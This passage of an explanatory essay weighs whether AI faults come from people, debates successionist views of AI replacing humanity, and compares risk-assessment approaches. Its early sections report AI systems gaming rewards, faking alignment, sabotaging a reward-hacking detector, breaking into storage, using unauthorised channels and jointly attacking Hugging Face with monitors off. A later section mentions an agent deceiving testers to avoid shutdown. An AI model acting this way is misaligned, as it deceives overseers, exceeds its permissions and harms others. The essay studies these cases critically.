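A supporter of the mirror argument has a good explanation for this. Human writing is full of villains, and a model that learns to deceive its users in one way may start to act like a character who would deceive them in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, provides some evidence for this. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters, and turning it up or down changed how misaligned the model was. Training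 the model on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

If this is right, the villain came from human writing, but the training brought him out. The trainers had chosen narrow examples about code, yet the effects went far beyond code. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other AI researchers how surprising they would find various possible results. Owain Evans, who led the project, said the researchers found the actual results very surprising.

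Deliberately training a model on bad code is unusual, but it is easy to accidentally reward one for cheating. **Reward hacking** means scoring well without doing the task as intended, like the coding agent that alters its tests. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when reward hacking succeeds. They gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they knew cheating would work.

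The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in its training, it also became worse on every measure of misalignment they used, although they hadn't trained it to misbehave in any of those ways. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

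The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model went on cheating just as much. As in the experiment with the computer security class, the same act had a different effect when someone had permitted it. The model seems to have learned to see its cheating as playing along with a game rather than as evidence that it was the kind of thing that breaks rules.

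This experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in models that people use, because the researchers picked tasks they knew were faulty and taught the model the tricks in advance. But the training of OpenAI's research model seems to have gone wrong in a similar way without anyone arranging it. OpenAI reports that one agent, which had to recreate a hidden program, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system rewarded it. This kind of complicated cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

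OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official channel, and it believes that some of them extended this habit to channels of their own, without permission. More serious cases, such as passing data to agents working on other tasks, also became more common during training. So a skill that OpenAI wanted its models to learn may have helped cause the attack as much as their cheating did.

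This is the company's interpretation of its own records, and if two things happened together in training, one didn't necessarily cause the other. METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour in such cases, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

### Human at one remove

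A defender of the people-first view can accept all these findings and still say that the fault is human. People chose the models' training data and which results to reward. They also chose to work so fast that they didn't notice they were sometimes rewarding cheating. On this view, every fault in a model is indirectly a human fault because people made the model.

This reply explains a good deal. OpenAI's models rarely give up on a task because the company trained them to keep going, which is what customers want. The reply is also right about pace. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training of the models it planned to release and held back its largest planned run. The company says the new safety work has caused significant costs and delays. Since it could slow down in August, it could have done so in June, though a company that slowed down alone might have fallen behind its rivals.

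But the reply that people chose the data and rewards is true whatever an AI system does, so it can't help predict what the system will do. It would still be true if all 1,200 agents had refused to attack Hugging Face. People chose the data for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but nobody could have predicted from this that Astra would do better on one test and worse on another. Betley's team had to train and test models to learn that insecure code would lead to talk of enslaving humanity, and that mentioning a class would prevent it.

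In 1935, scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned many of the animals that tried to eat them. The mistake was entirely human. But an ecologist who wants to predict where the toads will be in ten years studies how they breed and travel, and learns very little from records of the decision to release them.

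A supporter of the reply might say that one prediction does follow from it, that faults will become rarer when people work harder to prevent them. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's decoy test is evidence for this. But OpenAI built that test already knowing what it was looking for. When AISI tested a different situation a few weeks later, Astra did worse than the older model.

The reply is more useful for deciding who is to blame, if we ask what people could have known at the time. The first researchers to produce emergent misalignment could hardly have foreseen it. A developer that carelessly rewards cheating now doesn't have that excuse, because it can read the studies and the reports on Hugging Face. It knows that the model may pick up other faults, but it has to test the model to find out which ones.

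## If AI is part of us, would its replacing us be a loss?

If the faults of AI systems come indirectly from people, so do their achievements. Some writers conclude that AI could one day take humanity's place as children take the place of their parents, and that we should welcome this. Critics call this view successionism. Its supporters disagree about what would make the machines our heirs, and whether a world without people would be a loss depends a good deal on the answer.

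### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the idea famous in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit culture as well as genes, and culture had always needed human brains to carry it. Moravec expected robots to be as intelligent as people within about fifty years, after which he thought culture could grow without us. He compared the robots to children who help their parents for a time and then seek their own fortunes while the parents fade away. He thought very little need be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about us.

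Moravec also imagined a way for people to join the machines. A robot surgeon copies a patient's brain into a computer one thin layer at a time. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and its copy, and when he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer. In the end the skull is empty and the computer does all the thinking. Moravec believed the patient would survive, since a person is a pattern and the rest is "mere jelly".

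But the surgeon could make the same copy and leave the brain where it was. The patient would wake up next to a machine with his childhood memories. If somebody then proposed killing him because he would live on in the machine, he would surely refuse. He could be dead even if a perfect copy carried on his work and looked after his family.

### Hanson's definition of a gene

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to do AI research, doesn't need anyone's mind to move into a machine. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". His argument has four premises:

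1. Evolution taught us to fear powerful strangers who live alongside us and might compete with us.
2. Human-level AIs don't live alongside us. They will come after us, as descendants do.
3. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
4. We are giving AIs our cultural genes, such as love, laughter, music, markets and law, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build.

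Hanson concludes that anyone who fights AIs for being strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants. He compares fighting AIs to keeping everyone on Earth in case space settlers become a threat. The settlers would be our own descendants, so there is no rival yet to be hostile to.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, argues that Hanson misses a basic distinction. The argument certainly depends heavily on its third premise. If passing on culture is enough to make someone a descendant, a teacher's pupils are her descendants just as her children are, but she would hardly feel that a full classroom made up for the death of her son.

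It is also unclear why we should care what natural selection favours. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, did extremely well by the standard of natural selection. He fathered more than ninety children by secretly using his own sperm on his patients.

The second premise is the weakest, because Hanson accepts that hostility might make sense once there are people both on Earth and in space. If human-level AI arrives within a few decades, it will share the planet with many people alive today. Hanson was relaxed about this in 2023, partly because developers typically monitored and tested AI agents in great detail. But OpenAI had turned its monitors off when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

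### Is it prejudice to prefer people?

Another of Hanson's arguments doesn't depend on the word "descendant". In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he points out that human cultures have always changed, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now, so a person of thirty could find the people around them deeply foreign by the age of fifty. Our human descendants would then be "unaligned" too, and Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether our successors are born to human parents or built as machines.

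Robin Hanson thinks fear of AI is often prejudice. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributes our readiness to "other" AIs, or treat them as outsiders, to a dislike of metal minds and a fear of change. On Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he describes fear of AI as partiality towards humans and says that partiality also lies behind racism and sexism. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recalls thinking that "Robin Hanson is our Nietzsche" while listening to Hanson's conversations about AI and changing values.

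Hanson doesn't promise the older generation will be safe. He says we can hope that displaced people will live off their investments, but that this is "far from assured" in a world that changes so fast. He also admits that a single AI would be less likely to respect their property if it took over suddenly. So AI seems less exceptional as a danger in his argument, mostly because the human future looks more dangerous.

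### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is coming whatever we feel about it. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, he argues that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

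The last step of Sutton's argument, that power goes to the most intelligent, is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. Even if it holds, the argument gives us no particular reason to accept a future without people. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", so a future full of people with better memories would fit his argument equally well.

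Sutton is more enthusiastic than the argument requires. In his account of the universe, dust made stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but he expects designers to understand what they make. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he says we should embrace the step to designed things "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

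Today's AI doesn't fit the description very well. Developers often can't tell what a model has learned until they test it, so making one is closer to raising a child than to designing a bridge.

Sutton also disagrees with Hanson, who thinks it is a fact that AIs will be our descendants. Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to celebrate them as our offspring or to be horrified because they are not us. But if it is a choice, we need some other way of deciding whether the succession would be good. Patel suggests looking at what the successors would be like. The Nazis were human, he says, and we would still be very worried if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis.

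### "All our children"

Agüera y Arcas is less of a successionist than his language may suggest. At the end of his Antikythera chapter, he writes that we should expect the universe to fill with "aliens of every description", even in the unlikely event that life began only here and "they are all our children". He therefore still considers them aliens even if they descend from us.

He expects recognisable humans to be around in ten thousand years if we don't mess up, though not in ten million. He also notes that older forms of life, such as bacteria and solitary insects, survived the later evolutionary transitions. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a newcomer can do nearly every job the older form does. Faggella interviewed him in *AGI Symbiosis and the Arrow of Intelligence*, part of a series on which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. Even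 there he talked about merging and interdependence, which require people to still exist.

### The last person dies in 2310

Imagine that the last human being dies in 2310, aged ninety-seven, in a comfortable nursing home run by machines. Nobody killed anyone. People had fewer children each decade, and the machines kept the hospitals open until the end. By 2400 there are billions of machines. They restore old paintings, explore the ocean under the ice of one of Saturn's moons, and put on *Hamlet*. Whether "we" are still there depends on what the word means:

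| What "us" means | Are we there in 2400? |
|---|---|
| The same individuals | No, unless some people moved into machines and really survived |
| The same lineage | By culture yes, by DNA no |
| The same values | Only if the machines care about what we care about |
| The same kind of experience | Only if the machines feel, and feel roughly as we do |

The first meaning is too strict to be all that matters. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead by 2400 even if the world is full of our great-great-grandchildren, and most of us think that world would be much better than an empty one. Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations* compares the last generation to a castaway on a desert island, who can still think, draw and cook but despairs because he will never meet anyone again. Machines would relieve that sort of loneliness only if they counted as company.

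Hanson relies on the second meaning, which has some merit. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, have lasted in America for two and a half centuries by taking in converts and orphans, and nobody thinks a Shaker is less of a Shaker for having no Shaker ancestors. But a lineage can also survive without that being any comfort. Sutton suggests in the interview that we might be like the Neanderthals. Many living people get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, yet we still say, correctly, that the Neanderthals died out.

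On the third meaning, we learn very little from the performance of *Hamlet*. The machines might love the play, or they might stage it only because their software requires it. They might also love *Hamlet* and be cruel to one another. Patel says that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but they do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm, and he thinks this is a reasonable aim for AI. Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubts it, but says we can still give our children a good education.

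A person can want any of these things without wanting the others. Someone who wants only her culture to last may be content with 2400, while someone who cares only about her family's bloodline will consider it a catastrophe, even if the machines are happy.

### Does anyone hear the music?

Only the fourth meaning raises the question of whether anyone in 2400 can feel anything. Bostrom has described a possible future with astonishing technology and nobody to benefit from it, which he called a Disneyland without children. If the machines feel nothing, then no one hears the orchestra or is bored in the nursing homes, and no one is happy anywhere.

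Philosophers say that a being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. On many views of value, only beings that can feel have moral status. If pleasure and suffering are what matter, a world of unfeeling machines has no value. The same is true if what matters is friendship or achievement that somebody enjoys. The machines' descent from us doesn't change this, because a player piano also descends from us in Hanson's sense, even when nobody is there to enjoy the music.

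Some philosophers have disagreed. In 1903, G. E. Moore said that it was better for a beautiful world to exist than a heap of filth, even if nobody would ever see either. He later backed away from this view. Someone who still holds it could find some value in 2400 even if the machines feel nothing. But that value would lie in the beauty, so equally beautiful machines from another star would have just as much.

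If the machines do feel, their joy and pain count because the machines feel them. If two identical machines were in pain, one built by people and the other from a distant planet, we would have the same reason to help both. So shared origin adds little, whether or not the machines feel. It may be some evidence of what they feel, since a machine that learned from human writing might be more likely to develop something like human feelings, though it might only have learned to describe them.

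According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and warned that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors. If such systems can feel, he is right that owning them would be a serious wrong. But a duty to treat them well doesn't require us to die out and let them replace us.

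A successionist might say that replacing humanity with AI would be a gain if there were enough happy machines. Eighty billion machines, each as happy as one of the eight billion people they replaced, would have ten times the total happiness. Agüera y Arcas rejects this kind of addition, which would make the United States five times as good as Britain because it has five times as many people. He also denies that running an exact copy of the Earth on a computer, with a copy of you in it, would double the value of the world. He thinks life gets richer by becoming more varied. On that view, the disappearance of humanity would be a loss even if the machines flourished, just as the extinction of the snow leopard would be a loss even if there were plenty of other cats.

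We have no agreed test for whether machines feel anything, and a mistake in either direction could be terrible. We may wrongly decide that they feel nothing and mistreat billions of them, but we could begin to correct that mistake once we noticed it. If we let ourselves die out because we wrongly believed that machines were happy, no one would be left to discover the error. That is a strong reason not to hurry into letting them replace us.

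### Carlsmith on fear without hatred

The fullest reply to Hanson is *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (Carlsmith, 2024), a series of ten essays about how beings with different values should treat one another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) Carlsmith wants people to be gentle towards AI systems but doubts that the systems' values will be good. His opening essay recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska and tried to befriend them until one ate him.

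The fourth essay, *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, deals with Hanson directly. Carlsmith reconstructs the charge of prejudice roughly as follows: people who worry about AI fear it more than they fear future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize power or pursue values that would make the future worthless. According to the charge, AIs are no more likely to do these things, so the extra fear is just favouritism towards our own group.

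The argument depends on its second step, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to support it. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fill human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains us. But an AI could do a human job without having human values. And the law restrains people partly because somebody stronger enforces it, which may stop working if AIs hold most of the power.

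Carlsmith grants that people have a long record of mistaking the merely different for the dangerous, but argues that "not all fear is hatred". If your neighbour Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder people, you are right to fear him. Opponents of racism usually appeal to something that people share, such as personhood or the ability to suffer. A laptop lacks it, so we can still treat a laptop differently from a slave. Carlsmith adds that the best-known people who worry about AI don't care that it is made of silicon, and would generally count its welfare if it can feel. The experiments in which people found androids more threatening than plainer robots measure a different reaction from this worry.

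One reader replied that Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have no sense of being on the same side. AIs might be just as divided. This is a good objection to stories in which all AIs act as one, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face did band together.

Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human values more seriously. Hanson says that if our human descendants would drift towards values we would find horrifying even after careful thought, we should let them. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. Carlsmith answers that this is the wrong test, because almost any successor will be glad to have the values it has. Even beings that lived to cause suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered.

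Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad of how later generations' values changed, if they understood everything. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would come to see that he was wrong and be thankful that he hadn't stopped later generations from abolishing it. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason has much to do with how values change. He seems to want us to accept a future that we would reject on reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

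Even so, Carlsmith is uncomfortable with trying to control what future minds care about. Choosing to create a kind person instead of a cruel one isn't brainwashing, since the cruel one never exists. But he notes that AI training doesn't create a mind from scratch, so brainwashing is a more serious worry there. In his sixth essay, he looks for guidance in the liberal habits that let people with different values live side by side, such as respecting boundaries and sharing power. An admirer of the series commented that this would be nice but no workable plan for it exists. Carlsmith says that these habits aren't enough to guarantee a good future, and that it matters more to predict correctly what AI systems will do.

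### Who agreed to this?

The simplest objection to AI replacing us is that the people it would replace haven't agreed to it. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell mentions people who think the planet would be better off with intelligent machines and no humans. He replies, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that."

Hanson answers the point about the vote by saying he thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world, had they understood them in advance. He believes the public did roughly this to nuclear energy, and that progress would stop if every big change needed consent. This is a fair warning about giving everyone a veto, but a complete replacement differs from those earlier changes because nobody would be left to complain or to put things right. The weavers who lost their living to machines could protest, and their children could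 demand better laws.

Sutton says that most people have no influence over atom bombs or governments anyway, and that we should avoid feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. It would be odd to treat the first point, a complaint about the world, as permission to make things worse. Sutton also tells Patel he wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means this, he should oppose any succession that most people reject, even if he thinks it is inevitable.

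Humans could conceivably let AI succeed them voluntarily. People might choose for themselves to have no children, as they do in the story of 2310. But a couple who stay childless haven't agreed to anything on their neighbours' behalf, and their reasons would matter. If machines had bid up the price of land and energy until few people could afford a family, as in the worse version of gradual disempowerment, the choice would be much less free.

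In a discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one reader suggests that after decades among AIs, a person might want one of them as his descendant instead of biological children. The reader asks why someone who expects to feel this way in fifty years shouldn't change his mind now. One reason is that he may be wrong about what he will feel, and another is that he loses little by waiting to see what the AIs are like.

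The essay itself argues more bluntly that you are allowed to protect yourself and your lineage, and to have goals "just because you have them", without proving that they are good for the universe. Hanson could reply that a racist would say the same. But racism wrongs people who exist, whereas declining to build a machine wrongs nobody, just as a couple who stop at two children don't wrong the third they never had. Once there are machines that can feel, they will have moral claims of their own, and the fact that we were here first would be a very poor reason to delete them.

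## How does each view change a risk assessment?

Whatever becomes of humanity by 2400, a hospital manager may have to decide this month whether to let an AI agent order the medicines. Suppose the agent checks the stock every night, predicts what the wards will need and buys it without asking anyone. The manager wants to know what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each problem would be, and what to do first. She asks four assessors, each of whom relies on only one of the four claims:

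| Claim | Dangers listed | Evidence sought | First remedy | What the assessor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Staff forget how to order medicines themselves | A trial day with the agent switched off | Spare stock and regular practice | An agent that runs every day and buys the wrong things |
| Tool | A thief, a hijacker or a careless operator | Access records and past frauds | Passwords, training and penalties | Bad choices by the agent when everyone has done their job |
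| Social-flaw | Managers cut staff too far to save money | Budgets, contracts and who gains from the savings | Different targets, and a say for the staff | Faults that a fair and generous hospital would have too |
| Hazard | The agent's own choices | Tests in situations the agent hasn't met before | Spending limits and approval for unusual orders | Theft, or cuts that hurt patients while the agent works as intended |

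Suppose the agent has a target for reducing waste. The hospital has used its expensive antidote to antifreeze poisoning only once in three years, so the agent lets the last dose expire without replacing it. The tool assessor would find no thief and no careless operator. After a patient has gone without the antidote, the assessor could correctly say that somebody chose a bad target. But to list the problem beforehand, he would have had to ask what the agent might do to meet the target, and the tool claim gives him no reason to ask.

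An assessor who sees AI as a tool and has a limited budget looks first at the staff, because he expects to find the danger there. He can still test the AI, since sensible people test their tools, as carmakers eventually did with steering columns.

The social-flaw assessor may notice that the hospital is buying the agent in order to dismiss the pharmacist who would have spotted the empty shelf. The hazard assessor could test the agent for months without learning this. Someone who tests one system at a time would also miss gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system did what its buyer wanted.

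### When the electronics stop

Agüera y Arcas gives an example in which dependence on technology kills a great many people, though staff who can't order medicines without an agent may seem a minor worry beside theft or a rogue machine. "Dependency is vulnerability," he writes in his Antikythera chapter. His example is a nuclear bomb exploding in space high above the United States. The blast wouldn't reach the ground, but the electromagnetic pulse would, driving powerful currents through metal wires. He thinks it could destroy most of the electrical and electronic equipment in 48 states.

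The Pirahã would hardly notice such a pulse. He argues that it wouldn't have been a catastrophe for the United States in 1924 either, because only half of homes had electricity and the most important machinery was largely mechanical. Today water pumps, refineries, farms and lorries rely on electronics, so he expects that a pulse would quickly cause mass death.

He may be too pessimistic about the damage. An American nuclear test above the Pacific in 1962 put out some of the street lights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, but it didn't shut down the islands. In 2019, the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from utilities, concluded that a pulse could black out a region but would not bring down the whole national grid.

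Even a smaller pulse would support his point, though. The same explosion would do more harm now than in 1924 because people rely more on electronics. An assessor who looks only for dangerous people will list whoever sets off the bomb, but one who looks only for machines that choose harmful actions will list nothing, because these machines would hurt people when they stopped working.

In the hospital, the continuity assessor would ask which tasks would stop if the agent stopped, how soon the staff could take over, and whether anyone still knows how to do the work. Skills can disappear quickly once people stop using them. The United States Naval Academy dropped its lessons in navigating by the stars but brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation.

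Dependence also weakens the hazard assessor's remedies, since an off switch is of little use if the hospital can't manage for a few days without the agent.

### Counting risks by cause

A real assessor would probably start from somebody else's list. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the risks that other documents describe. They coded each one by whether the document attributed it to people or to AI, and by whether the harm was intentional. The database has more than doubled since then:

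| | First version, 2024 | Latest figures, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | 777 | 1,725 |
| Caused by AI | 51% | 42% |
| Caused by humans | 34% | 38% |
| Other or unclear cause | 15% | 21% |
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |

The percentages count entries in documents, so a change in them doesn't show that AI now causes a smaller share of the danger and people a larger one. If one document divides discrimination into twelve kinds and mentions nuclear war once, discrimination gets twelve entries and nuclear war gets one. The percentages can also change simply because the team adds documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine new documents added about 200 categories of risk. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are.

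The coding also follows each document's own wording. If one writer says that Amazon's hiring program discriminated against women, and another says that Amazon's managers used a program that did so, the same event could be coded once as caused by AI and once as caused by people. Slattery and colleagues accept that this division is too simple, because many risks come from people and AI systems together.

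The share of risks classed as intentional, 35 per cent, doesn't measure misuse either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't require the goal to be a person's. An agent that deceived its testers to avoid being switched off could therefore count as both AI-caused and intentional. Someone who accepts the tool claim would say that no real case fits both categories.

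Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI systems. But the best remedy may not match the cause, as with the scalded hotel guest. A limit on order size can stop a tired pharmacist's typing error, and staff who check the orders can catch many of an AI agent's mistakes.

### Incidents and expert guesses

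Incident records seem to favour the people-first side. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* applies the same coding to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to people rather than AI. Fraud and scams became more common. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reports.

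These trends are probably real, since convincing fake videos have become much cheaper to make. But people choose which incidents to report, and an AI model classifies them. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen, while an agent that misbehaves inside a company may never appear in the database. The data also end in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. And past incidents provide little evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

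The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports 272 experts' estimates of likelihood and severity. The experts thought that, if organisations carried on as they were, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophes included events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage in 2005, so the threshold was lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

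The experts then imagined that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Five risks still had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe:

- dangerous AI capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the concentration of power

No single claim covers this list. Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly misuse, while inequality and the concentration of power fit the social-flaw claim. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and simple failures, so the estimate doesn't show which of these the experts feared most.

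The experts thought that users and the public were the most exposed to harm, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with it. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of the duty to act, the ability to act and the contribution to the harm. The responsibility ratings can help an assessor decide where to intervene, but not whom to blame, because a regulator might score highly just for having the power to help.

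### The slope and the avalanche

Some harms involve neither a malicious person nor a faulty machine. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the usual division of risks into misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm. They propose also taking a structural perspective, which means examining how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology. They compare this to asking why a mountain slope was so steep, as well as what set off the avalanche.

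Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the railways before the First World War. According to one account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables meant that armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure on governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. If the account is right, the trains contributed to the war even though they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think AI might have a similar effect if it helped countries track one another's nuclear missiles, because a government that feared losing its missiles might fire them first.

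Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical failure. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car's vision, which commentators first blamed, had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

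The backup driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The tool assessor could point to the driver, the hazard assessor to the software, and the social-flaw assessor to competition with other companies, and each would be partly right. A more attentive driver might well have saved the woman's life, but other engineers under the same pressure would still have had a reason to switch off the brake.

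In the International AI Safety Report, malicious use corresponds closely to misuse, and malfunctions to accidents. The systemic category resembles the structural perspective but covers harms that spread widely through society, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what made any harm more likely. The Uber crash would be a malfunction in the report and a structural failure for Zwetsloot and Dafoe. An assessor who uses the report's three categories should therefore ask about competitive pressure under each one, or her list may omit a rushed launch.

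Calling a risk structural can also excuse people too easily. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter says that disasters caused by negligence would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, adds that people blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX airliners even though they call them accidents, while "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. People at Uber were under a great deal of pressure, but particular people also chose to turn off a brake. A good assessment would record the pressure and name whoever has the power to reduce it.

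### An invented example

The difference between these views can change a financial decision. In this example, which uses invented figures, a company lets AI agents pay its suppliers. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will misuse the agents and a 3 per cent chance that the agents will do something harmful that nobody requested. Either event would cost $10 million.

The expected loss is the average yearly loss the company would have over many years if the chances stayed the same. For misuse, it is 0.02 × $10 million, or $0.2 million. For unrequested agent action, it is 0.03 × $10 million, or $0.3 million. The total is $0.5 million a year.

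The company could halve the chance of misuse with better passwords and staff checks, or halve the chance of unrequested action by testing the agents and limiting what they can do. Managers are also rushing to get the agents running before a rival's, which doubles both chances. Without the rush, the chance of misuse would be 1 per cent and the chance of unrequested action 1.5 per cent.

| Remedy | Misuse | Agent action | Expected yearly loss |
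|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20m | $0.30m | $0.50m |
| Halve misuse | $0.10m | $0.30m | $0.40m |
| Halve agent action | $0.20m | $0.15m | $0.35m |
| End the rush | $0.10m | $0.15m | $0.25m |

An assessor who counts only misuse would put the total at $0.2 million and leave out 60 per cent of the expected loss. He would think that better passwords halve the company's risk, when they reduce it by only a fifth.

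Ending the rush, the remedy the social-flaw claim suggests, is the best in the table, even though the agents' own actions account for most of the loss. The agents are dangerous, and hurry makes them more dangerous, so changing what managers reward can do more good than changing the agents.

But the company can see the full value of slowing down only if it counts the agents' actions. Suppose slowing down costs $0.2 million a year in lost business. The assessor who counts only misuse would expect it to save $0.1 million and would advise the company to keep rushing. Slowing down actually saves $0.25 million, so it is worth the cost.

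The result also depends on how much rushing raises the risk. If it raised both chances by a quarter instead of doubling them, ending the rush would leave an expected loss of $0.4 million, and limiting the agents would be better. So besides suspecting managers, the social-flaw assessor needs evidence of the size of this effect, which might come from comparing near misses in rushed and unrushed projects.

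A more general objection to sums like these comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI risk have no proper foundation. A car insurer can work from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable records or known odds, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly discussing catastrophes, but the 3 per cent in the example would also be hard to defend because companies have used such agents for only a short time.

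A range can show uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose the company knows only that the yearly chance of unrequested agent action is between 0.5 and 10 per cent. Halving misuse still saves $0.1 million. Halving agent action saves between $0.025 million and $0.5 million, so the company can't tell which is better. But if the hurry doubles both chances, ending it saves between $0.125 million and $0.6 million, which is more than either of the other remedies saves at every point in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that still help when the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

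An average can also hide the possibility of ruin. A company with $8 million in the bank could not survive either event, so it might reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid one.

### Rules for users and rules for developers

Governments face a similar choice. They can regulate what people do with AI, for example by requiring hospitals to have a pharmacist approve unusual orders. Or they can regulate the models and the companies that develop them. A developer that corrects a fault protects every hospital using its model, but it doesn't know which antidotes a particular hospital needs.

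People who accept the tool claim or the social-flaw claim will often prefer rules on uses, though they can also support rules on developers, since developers are people. The hazard claim gives a stronger reason to regulate models, because a fault in a model may carry over into uses nobody expected.

The European Union's AI Act does both. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, with a few exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. It also sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July postponed these rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The July law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from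 December 2026.

The Act's outright bans cover only a small part of what goes wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 4 per cent of the incidents reported in 2025 as "unacceptable" under the Act, although that share had risen every year since 2022.

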